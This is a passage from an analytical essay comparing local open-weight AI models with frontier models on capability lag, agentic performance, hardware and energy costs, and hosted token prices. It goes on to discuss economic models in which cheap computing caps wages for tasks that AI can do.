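The top model of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ran on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory, while the 2023 model fits in 24 GB. The bigger machine explains little of the improvement, because Qwen3-32B, which fits on one RTX 5090, scored 69.5%. The 2024 figure is probably too low. It comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 26% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, while Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model that also fitted on one card that year, scored 47%. The rise from 2023 to 2025 was large, but more of it may have happened by 2024 than the three figures show.

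The success rate also depends on the type of question. The best local model handled 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. In architecture and engineering, about 41% of the reasoning questions were solved by at least one local model. The chat answers were compared with an open model's answers, so a tie doesn't show that the local model was as good as the best closed model.

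### Long tasks

Every query in the main study was a single question with a single answer. The study therefore left out long conversations, work with long documents and, most importantly, agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. Repairing the shopkeeper's website is agentic work.

Small differences in reliability matter much more in long tasks than in short ones. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step job about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish only about 8% of the time. Real agents correct some of their errors, so the difference is usually smaller. But a model that answers most single questions well can still fail at most long jobs.

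Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with 80 tasks on a computer's command line and 165 general-assistant tasks that required tools. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the 71.3% success rate, completed 28.2% of the command-line tasks on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. MiniMax-M2.5, a newer model, had the best local results, completing 37.5% of the command-line tasks and 14.2% of the assistant tasks. Qwen3-30B, which would fit on a gaming card, completed 6.4% of the assistant tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 did only about two percentage points better on a data-centre server, so the home hardware was not the main problem. The test included no closed models, so it can't establish whether local models lag behind them, but it does show that the 71.3% success rate is a poor guide to performance on agentic work.

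The best open models do not necessarily lag further behind on long tasks, however. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, calculates a lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), close to Epoch AI's general figure. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla's figure is for the best open models, not those that fit on a gaming card.

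### Catching up without drawing level

Local models keep getting better, even if they never catch the frontier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks their progress on almost constant hardware. It compares leading open-weight models, chosen about six months apart, that could run at 5 tokens per second or faster on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop always had 128 GB of memory, but its memory bandwidth rose by about half. The models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index were 10 in May 2024, then 16, 14 and 33, and finally 47 in May 2026.

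*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* attributes most of the gain, made on nearly the same machine, to mixture-of-experts models, heavier quantization and better training of small models. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored highest but takes up most of the laptop's memory. Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB at 4 bits, so a gaming card could run a model almost as good. The paper describes the rise as a doubling every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. The projection is doubtful because a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20, and the trend may not last.

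A fixed lag therefore has two consequences. Any given capability eventually becomes available at home, but by then the frontier has moved on. Mozilla's figures make this precise. The length of task that closed models can handle has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

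When closed models can manage a 12-hour task, open ones can manage a task of about 7 hours. If the lag and the doubling time stay the same, 5.5 months later the figures will be 24 and 14 hours. Open models will have passed 12 hours, but the gap will have doubled from about 5 hours to 10. If a local model lagged by ten months, closed models would handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as it could.

Mozilla also reports that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the same kind of extrapolation failed for Dborin's index.

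Whether a local model's absolute ability or its gap to the best models matters more depends on the use. Once a local model can reliably repair a shopkeeper's broken online shopping cart, it remains useful for that job however far the frontier advances. The gap matters more when people compete directly, for example when two companies race to design the same product or an attacker tries to get past a defender with better software. A commenter on the forum analysis, who had access to Claude Opus 4.6, reported sometimes choosing the weaker Qwen3.6-27B for programming because it needed close supervision, which made it easier to keep understanding the code.

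### Whether the lag will last

Capabilities may not keep reaching home computers after a similar delay. Someone has to train suitable models and publish the weights, and companies can stop doing this. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, although both companies publish the weights of other models. If every developer stopped publishing, people could still use the weights they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by roughly a month every month. So far, the evidence doesn't suggest that developers in general are stopping. According to Mozilla, a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and the US government considered banning open models but decided against it.

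Small models may also reach a limit on how much knowledge they can store. Muse Glimmer's 16.8 GB file can't hold more than 16.8 GB of information, however well Meta trains it, and a larger model has room for more facts. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.5% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.5%. Weaker reasoning may explain some of that gap. On MMLU-Pro, Epoch AI's data show one-card models rising from 25% in October 2023 to 82% in July 2025, five points below the best frontier score, so the limit wasn't yet obvious on that test. A local model can also look facts up in files or on the web, so a shortage of stored facts would hurt most in work that depends on obscure facts the model doesn't look up.

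Finally, Epoch AI can compare only models with enough published results, so its estimates miss any stronger models that companies keep for internal use. Models can also be months old by the time they are released. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, and that even if Anthropic's Mythos finished training as early as mid-February, the delay before the release of Fable was only 114 days. That is still nearly as long as the four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates. Developers of open models also need time between training and release, so the estimates miss less than the full delay.

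Withholding the strongest models could also slow the progress of open models, because open-model developers catch up partly by studying released closed models and using their output for distillation. The lag behind released models might then stay the same or even shrink while the lag behind the best systems grew.

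## What it costs to run a model at home

Even a model several months behind the frontier could take over a lot of paid work if it cost almost nothing to run. The weights are free to download, but for most home users the computer accounts for nearly all of the cost of each token. Anyone who would have to buy a computer can usually get the same kind of model more cheaply from a hosting company, which runs the model on its own servers and charges by the token.

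### The cost of a token

Running a model at home costs money for hardware and for electricity:

cost per token = (purchase price ÷ hours of use + power × electricity price) ÷ tokens per hour

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar formula for data centres, with extra terms for cooling and maintenance.

Suppose a machine costs $3,600, lasts three years, draws 500 watts and generates 100 tokens per second, and electricity costs $0.15 per kWh. Three years is 26,280 hours, so in constant use the purchase price comes to about $0.137 per hour. Electricity adds $0.075 per hour. The machine generates 360,000 tokens per hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.59. If the owner uses it only 10% of the time, the same purchase price covers a tenth as many hours, and a million tokens cost about $4.

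Graphics cards have become much more expensive since early 2026, during a shortage of memory chips. In January, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) priced an RTX 5090 at $2,000. TechSpot later reported a price of $5,090 in *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* puts the cheapest air-cooled cards at three times the list price or more, about $6,000. The smaller RTX 5080 reached $2,000 in late October, twice its list price, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months.

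If the graphics card accounted for $2,000 of the original $3,600, the same machine with a $6,000 card costs $7,600. The table gives the cost per million tokens for both machine prices.

| Use | Hours over three years | $3,600 machine | $7,600 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 26,280 | $0.59 | $1.01 |
| 160 hours a month | 5,760 | $1.94 | $3.87 |
| 10% of the time | 2,628 | $4.01 | $8.24 |
| One hour a day | 1,095 | $9.34 | $19.49 |

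Costs also depend on how fast the model runs. On an RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer's costs would be less than half these figures with its drafting model and a third above them without it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues list hosted prices from August 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Qwen3-32B, which fits on one RTX 5090, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.45 per million output tokens. Input can make up most of the bill. At eight input tokens per output token, a typical ratio for general use, a million output tokens and their input cost $1.25. At 25 input tokens per output token, as in some agentic work, the total was $2.95. There is no per-token fee for input on a home machine, but processing it takes time.

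A home machine can therefore compete with a hosted model on cost when it is in constant use, but not when it is in use 10% of the time. Even if hosted prices had tripled since August 2025, general use would cost less than half as much on a hosted model as on the $7,600 machine at 10% use. Jobs with very long inputs would cost about the same on both.

Estimates of how soon a machine pays for itself depend heavily on how much work the owner has for it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes 160 hours of use a month and compares the local cost with what a commercial service would charge for all the tokens the machine could produce in that time. This comparison suits only an office that keeps the machine busy all day. An office that needs half as many tokens saves about half as much each month, so it takes about twice as long to recover the purchase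 price.

### Why data centres are usually cheaper

The main reason is batching, or serving many users at once, so that they share the cost of each pass through the weights.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the effect for Kimi K2.6, a model with one trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter the weights take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 TB per second. One reading therefore takes 0.868 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 readings. Each user also has a separate KV cache. After a prompt of 8,000 tokens it averages 265 MiB, and reading it adds about 0.5 milliseconds per answer. The time the rack needs to write 1,000 tokens for every user is then:

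time = 868 ms + 0.5 ms × number of users

A single user would get about 1,150 tokens per second. With 870 users, the rack takes about 1,303 milliseconds to write 870,000 tokens (1,000 for each user), or roughly 668,000 per second. Total output rises about 580-fold, while each user waits only 50% longer. Adding users beyond 870 doesn't increase total output, because the chips are already calculating as fast as they can. Longer prompts lower this limit to, for example, about 130 users with 25,000 tokens of input, so batching helps less with agentic work.

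Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI checked its performance model against 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 30% of their memory bandwidth and 65% of their calculating speed. Each token also took another 5 milliseconds. These corrections reduced the rack's estimated output by more than a third, to about 400,000 tokens per second. Batching still helps, because the extra delay is the same for one user as for hundreds.

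Data centres need this advantage because their hardware is so expensive. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $23 per hour, or 63 times the hourly cost of the $7,600 home machine in constant use. To match the home machine's cost per token, the server would have to generate about 6,300 tokens per second. At Epoch AI's corrected rate, eight chips would generate about 44,000 per second, even with a model more than 30 times as large as Muse Glimmer. A million tokens would then cost about 14 cents, excluding the company's profit. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different chips and the rack links its chips more closely than separate servers could.

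A server, like a gaming PC, costs more per task when it is underused. *The Reasoning Tax* assumes enough work to keep the server busy, and warns that owners with light or irregular demand may do better to pay for a cloud service.

Home users can batch requests too, if they have enough of them. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, an RTX 5090 running the small Qwen3-8B handled 128 requests at once, using about $0.0015 of electricity per million tokens. Hardware added one to five cents per million tokens, leaving the total far below most cloud prices. This suits a company processing a large archive of documents. But at one million tokens a day, by the study's calculation, a $2,000 card would take about 24 years to pay for itself compared with a cloud service. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take about 292 days. A $6,000 card would take 72 years at the lower volume and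 about two and a half years at the higher one.

### Energy

Batching also saves energy, because each additional user adds only a little to the power a chip draws. Saad-Falcon and colleagues first compared chips without batching, sending each chip one request at a time. An Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as an Apple M4 Max running the same Qwen3 models. It also finished sooner, so its accuracy per joule, which accounts for time, was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high.

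When the B200 handled 64 requests at once, its accuracy per joule rose by a further factor of 11 to 20. With Qwen3-8B, the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Together, the two results imply that a B200 running that model at that load gets about 28 times as much accuracy per joule as the Apple machine.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found a similar effect on a server with eight H100 chips. Cutting the load to one request at a time reduced output 11-fold but power use only 1.5-fold, and each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average. Both studies measured only the accelerators. Google has estimated that its whole serving system uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the active accelerators, which reduces a data centre's lead but doesn't come close to cancelling it.

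Phones are unusually energy-efficient for very small models. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro running a model with 4 billion parameters got about twice as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max, but took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 seconds for the M4 Max. Offloading reduces energy efficiency. With 57% to 91% of the weights of two large models offloaded, Yang and Armour measured 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as they would have expected if the weights had fitted.

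Even an inefficient home machine adds little to its owner's electricity bill. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card. The card used between 0.27 and 2.48 joules per token. At $0.15 per kWh, the highest figure comes to about 10 cents per million tokens, not counting the rest of the computer.

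Reasoning raises the energy per answer, mostly because the model writes more tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-4B used 3,590 joules per prompt instead of 879, but a thousand such prompts would still cost about 15 cents. Yang and Armour found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Reasoning also raised the median score by 4.5 points, although 8 of the 44 models they tested both ways scored lower with it, partly because some reached the length limit before finishing their answers.

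Hardware costs far more than the electricity it uses. For a workload that one high-end workstation card can handle, Yang and Armour estimate that the hardware costs $24,000 to $34,000, depending on the type, and the electricity costs $500 to $1,700 a year. The purchase price would cover at least 14 years of electricity.

### Reasons to run a model at home anyway

People who already own the hardware can leave out its price and count only electricity. For the shopkeeper's gaming PC, at 500 watts and 75 tokens per second, that is about $0.28 per million tokens. A repair that takes 200,000 tokens costs her less than six cents and takes about 45 minutes. The same job would cost about 59 cents on a hosted Qwen3-32B if the model read 25 tokens for every token it wrote. Both amounts are tiny compared with a freelancer's fee. If she no longer plays games and could sell the card for several thousand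 dollars, keeping it also has a cost.

Privacy can justify a higher cost. Frank Nagle, who studies the economics of open-source software at MIT, points out in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that a company running an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data elsewhere. A doctor might pay several times the hosted price to keep patient records private. Any machine the user controls offers the same privacy, including an office server.

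A local model has no usage quota, but the machine's speed limits its output. At 100 tokens per second, it can write at most 8.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates from company-wide figures that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day, and one home machine could supply that much for one employee. It also reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. One home machine couldn't produce that many, even with a much smaller model.

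Nobody can withdraw a model file that is already on the user's disk. A company that sells access to a closed model can retire it, change it, raise the price or close a customer's account. People who rent access to an open-weight model have much of the same protection as those who run it at home, because they can move to another host if they lose one. In 2025, 16 companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter.

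### How open weights lower prices for everyone

Open weights can lower prices even for people who never download a model. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so the hosts have to compete on price. Their low prices then limit what a closed company can charge:

closed price ≤ open price + what the customer would pay for the closed model's advantages

If the closed company charges more than this, customers do better by switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this can limit the company's price even if no one switches, because the company knows that customers could leave. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

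*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) has the best data on competition between hosts. It covers prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, which accounted for just under 1% of the market. Weighted by usage, the average price per million input tokens was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, and the five services that sold Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price.

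Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, as expected if competition lowers prices. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and hosts may prefer models that are cheap to run. The averages also don't compare equally good models, since the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on the GPQA science questions.

There is less evidence that open models also hold down the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue consider it likely, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as companies pricing below cost to drive out rivals. Prices within each family of models also changed little during their five months of data. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed competitors cut prices measurably after each major open release. Prices were falling across the market, though, so some of these cuts might have happened anyway.

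Customers were also willing to pay more for closed models. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of revenue. Nagle and Yue suggest the reasons may include switching costs, trust in a brand and concern about foreign models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. That figure compares different models, so the cheaper ones may have attracted little extra use partly because they were worse.

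Customers on OpenRouter have since moved towards open models. The investor Tunguz put open models' share of tokens at 69.1% in mid-2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and a share of tokens isn't a share of revenue, but companies selling closed models there probably face stronger price competition than they did in 2025.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by 1.0 to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This probably understates the benefit of open models, because it assumes that closed companies wouldn't raise their prices without open rivals. The estimate therefore excludes any effect of open models as a "competitive floor", the term Nagle (2025) uses in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in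 the AI Era*.

### What removes the cost barrier

For most people, AI is becoming more affordable mainly because the price of inference is falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 600-fold drop. Open weights help pass such savings on to users, because a host that keeps too much as profit can lose customers to another host. Running the model at home usually makes AI less affordable. At the August 2025 price, $7,600 would buy almost 17 billion output tokens from a hosted Qwen3-32B. The home machine would have to run constantly for more than five years to generate that many.

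Smaller models account for the savings in some research that seems to show the benefit of running models locally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy questions to small models on Apple machines and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. With a realistic error rate in sorting the questions, the system cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. But they used OpenRouter's prices for the small models too, and they attribute most of the gain to the models' size, so a customer could save about as much by renting both the small and large models.

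Frontier reasoning models are still expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens for them and warns of a two-tier system in which only the richest users can afford the best tools. Hosted prices could also rise. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows only 3.4-fold. It expects access to frontier models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. People who already own a good graphics card would be partly protected from such a rise, but anyone buying one would compete with data centres for many of the same components.

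## How the price of computing limits wages

A business saves money by automating a task only if the machine does it for less than a person would. This has protected a lot of work that computers could technically do from automation. As computing gets cheaper, its price begins to limit what people can charge for the same work.

### When automation pays

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, measured the cost barrier to automation with computer vision, software that interprets images. In their model, a company automates a task if a system can do it as well as a competent worker and costs less over five years than the worker's pay for that task.

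One study gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Visually checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating it would save roughly $14,000 a year. The study's standard estimate for a vision system is $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Over five years, the bakery would spend about $3 million to save $70,000.

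One study estimated that US businesses outside farming would find it worthwhile to automate vision tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay that goes to such tasks. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the figure rose only to 49%, because many firms spend too little on any one task to justify even a modest project. The main obstacle was the upfront cost of building a system for one task in one company. Running the system was a minor expense. The study priced a cloud graphics chip at $0.34 an hour, and changing that price had little effect on the results.

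General-purpose models have removed much of this upfront cost. A developer trains one model for thousands of tasks, and the shopkeeper can describe a fault to it in ordinary language. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by members of the same research team, predicted that automation would slow after a first wave, until companies found new business models or costs fell sharply. Selling access to a general model by the token is one such business model, and it suits small firms like the bakery.

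*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) revises the earlier estimate for vision tasks. It finds that firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and far more if one system served every firm with the same task. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the newer model also allows for automating part of a task.

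Companies that already buy AI seem to care little about the price of tokens. Anthropic (2025) found that its business customers tended to use Claude more for tasks that cost more. Typical computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated usage. But the data cover only paying customers, so they can't show how many companies the price deters.

Cost can still be a barrier to using AI for the hardest work. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's data to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. On the longest tasks it could manage, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and could be several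 times too high.

Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, quotes an Nvidia vice president whose team spends far more on computing than on its employees. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares two budgets rather than the costs of two ways of doing the same job, and a team that develops AI may use much of its computing for experiments.

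### The compute-anchored wage

Once AI can do a task, its cost limits what people can earn from that task. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, calls this limit the compute-anchored wage. Where an employer could equally well use a person or an AI agent:

W ≤ λ × k × r

- W is the hourly wage for the task.
- r is the price of renting one unit of computing for an hour, such as one Nvidia H100 chip.
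- k is the number of units an agent needs for one hour of agent work.
- λ (lambda) is the number of hours of agent work that match one hour of human work. It is above 1 if the person is more productive than the agent, and below 1 if the agent is.

An hour of agent work costs k × r, so replacing an hour of human work costs λ × k × r. Suppose this comes to $2. Zhu's proof compares the wage with this cost:

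- If people charge less than $2 an hour, employers hire only people. The ceiling exists but has no effect.
- If people charge more than $2, employers use only agents. Someone who holds out for $5 gets no work of this kind.
- If people charge exactly $2, employers don't mind which they use, and people and agents can work side by side.

So anyone still paid to do the task earns at most $2 an hour. The proof assumes competitive markets and an employer who doesn't care who does the work.

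Zhu then puts prices from 2024 and 2025 into the formula. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour. Zhu assumes that a frontier model needs one H100 for each hour of agent work and that a small model on a simpler task needs a twentieth of one.

| Productivity | Ceiling with a small model | Ceiling with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent twice as productive (λ = 0.5) | $0.05 an hour | $1 an hour |
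| Equal (λ = 1) | $0.10 an hour | $2 an hour |
| Person twice as productive (λ = 2) | $0.20 an hour | $4 an hour |

These are illustrations based on rough assumptions. Zhu's range for a frontier model is half an H100 to two, which alone would change the $2 figure to anywhere between $1 and $4. Few people in a rich country would work for any of these amounts, so they would probably stop doing the task for pay rather than do it for $2 an hour.

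Anyone can copy an AI model for free, but each copy needs a chip and electricity to run, and a chip that is busy with one job has less capacity for others. The ceiling on wages therefore reaches zero only if computing becomes free or the task stops needing any. It can still fall a long way. If better software halved k every year while r stayed the same, a $2 ceiling would drop to about 6 cents in five years. A chip shortage raises the ceiling, which doubles when the price of computing doubles.

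### The ceiling set by a home machine

The same formula works for a computer at home. The $3,600 machine in the earlier cost estimate costs about $0.21 an hour in constant use and writes 360,000 tokens an hour. Suppose the model needs 200,000 tokens for a task that takes a person one hour. This is within the range in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which puts GPT-5's usage at 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work on METR's software tasks. If those tokens produce work as good as the person's, λ is 1 and:

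k = 200,000 ÷ 360,000 ≈ 0.56 machine-hours

ceiling = 1 × 0.56 × $0.21 ≈ $0.12 an hour

With 100,000 tokens the ceiling would be 6 cents, and with a million it would be 59 cents. A $7,600 machine used only 10% of the time would raise the 12 cents to about $1.65. Even that is far below what a freelance programmer charges, so large errors in the hardware cost hardly matter. The assumption that the model can finish the job matters much more, because a model that fits on a gaming card may need more tokens than GPT-5, or may fail however many it writes.

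### When cheaper AI raises wages

The ceiling applies to individual tasks, and most jobs combine several. In Zhu's comparison, AI could do about 80% of a junior paralegal's work and about 30% of a senior lawyer's. Cheap AI lowers the value of most of what the paralegal does. It could raise the value of the lawyer's remaining work, such as planning a case and dealing with clients, because the lawyer can handle more cases.

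Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily employers can replace one input with another. In Zhu's more general model:

human wage ÷ cost of an agent-hour = constant × (agent-hours ÷ human hours)^(1/σ)

Suppose the cost of an agent-hour halves and employers respond by using twice as many agent-hours per worker. The effect on the human wage depends on how easily agents can replace people, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If they are close substitutes (σ = 10), the wage rises by only 7% relative to the cost of an agent-hour, which means it falls by about 46%. If they are complements (σ = 0.5), the wage quadruples relative to that cost, which means it doubles. At σ = 1, the wage stays the same.

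Programmers can't charge more per hour than AI agents cost for tasks the agents do equally well, even if cheaper programming increases demand so much that programmers have more work in total. People may also find work through comparative advantage, by specialising in tasks where AI's lead over them is smallest. Zhu points out that comparative advantage determines which tasks people do but doesn't set their pay for tasks where AI can replace them.

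### A race between automation and investment

Zhu's formula takes the price of computing as given and applies to one kind of task at a time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a whole economy as it moves toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can.

They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do each task. At any time, capital, which includes computers and other machines, can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only poorly makes up for doing less of another.

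At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, output grows, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But as those tasks become fewer, more workers crowd into each of them. Eventually there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and some have to take work that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only as much as the capital that could do the same work. This happens when:

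share of tasks that machines can do = capital ÷ (capital + labour)

Here one unit of capital does as much work as one unit of labour. The turning point comes when machines can do 50% of tasks if the economy has equal amounts of both, and about 91% if it has ten times as much capital as labour. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, even though 9% of tasks still need people.

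Investment delays the fall in wages. If the economy accumulated 20 units of capital per unit of labour instead of 10, the turning point would move from 91% to about 95%. Automation makes labour less scarce and capital accumulation makes it scarcer, so wages depend on which happens faster.

In the long run, wages depend on whether human work has a maximum complexity. It might, since the brain's computing ability is finite. In that case, machines would eventually be able to do every task, and wages would collapse however much people invested. If complexity has no limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough very complex tasks remain, but otherwise they eventually collapse too.

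Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, automation continues at its historical pace and wages keep rising. In two others, machines can do all work, after 20 years in one and 5 in the other, and wages collapse while output grows about ten times as fast as in the first. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. A sharp fall in pay after a burst of automation could therefore be temporary.

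### A wage that survives while labour's share shrinks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a more extreme assumption. Given enough computing, AI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines, and the supply of computing grows without limit. Even then, people who compete with AI earn a positive wage:

wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

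If it takes 10 units of computing to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce $3 worth of goods elsewhere, the hour is worth $30. An employer who pays the person less than that saves money by not using AI. People earn the most by specialising in whatever takes AI the most computing.

The share of income that goes to labour is a different matter. In the simplest version of the model:

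labour's share = computing needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + the computing that exists)

Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing. If the economy has 100 units, labour earns half of all income. If it later has 9,900 units, labour earns 1% and the owners of computing earn the other 99%, although nobody's wage needs to have fallen.

The wage would depend on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15, so at $2 an hour per H100, matching a brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. Zhu's $2 ceiling assumes that one H100 can replace a person, which implies that AI needs only a tenth to a thousandth of a brain's computing to do so. People could still earn a good wage if their work required as much computing as a brain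 performs, but not if a gaming card could do it.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If their leaving can't increase total output, their work in the AI economy must be worth at least what they would produce in the zone. The argument can fail if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy could also use, and even if it holds, some individuals could earn less than before.

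This conclusion is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, if technology is otherwise unchanged, wages after full automation equal wages before any automation, and they are higher for much of the time in between. Restrepo's result is therefore compatible with a large fall from today's wages, which already benefit from a great deal of partial automation.

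### Gradual or sudden change

The transition to that long-run outcome matters to people working now. Restrepo describes two kinds, which can occur in the same economy at different times.

In the first case, AI can do a task, but computing is too scarce to use on it until supply grows. Companies automate the least demanding tasks first, workers move to other tasks gradually, and wages change smoothly. In the second case, computing is plentiful and technology is the limit, so companies automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Wages can then drop overnight, especially for people who have no other task to move to. Before that, they may have earned a large premium because nobody else could do work that the economy needed.

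Cheap local models would probably make routine computer work follow the second path. Under the assumptions used for the 12-cent ceiling, one home machine could do about 43 hours of human work per day, far more than a small shop needs. The shopkeeper therefore needs a good enough model rather than more computing. When a developer publishes one, everyone with a suitable graphics card can start using it that day.

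In slides titled *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable uses of AI could take so much computing that the rest of the economy would have to wait. Home machines would affect wages most in that case, because their owners wouldn't have to outbid anyone for data-centre time.

Work that needs a frontier model could follow the first path, since demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. A freelancer who does routine website repairs might then lose most of that income within months of a good open-weight model's release, while a programmer on harder projects might have years to adjust.

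### Barriers that cheap computing leaves in place

A low price helps only if the work is good enough, and finding that out usually takes a person's time. Suppose an employer lets a model try a task once, has someone check the result and hires a person if the model has failed:

expected cost = computing + checking + (chance of failure × person's fee)

Suppose a freelancer charges $50 for a repair that an AI model could attempt first. The computing costs 12 cents, and checking the result takes 15 minutes at $50 an hour, or $12.50. If the model succeeds half the time, the expected cost, including hiring the freelancer when it fails, is $37.62, so the model is worth trying. If it succeeds one time in five, the expected cost is $52.62, and hiring the freelancer straight away is cheaper. Free computing would lower either figure by only 12 cents. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* likewise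 argues that human verification, not computing, is the main cost of complex tasks.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that took experts seven hours on average. Other experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a human expert's in 47.6% of cases, and each comparison took them over an hour. If checking took exactly an hour, the successes needed no further work and experts did the remaining tasks themselves, trying the model once would cut the expert's average time per task from 7 hours to about 4.7. That is a useful saving, but people would still do most of the work. Models have improved since then, which lowers the chance of failure but doesn't automatically make checking faster.

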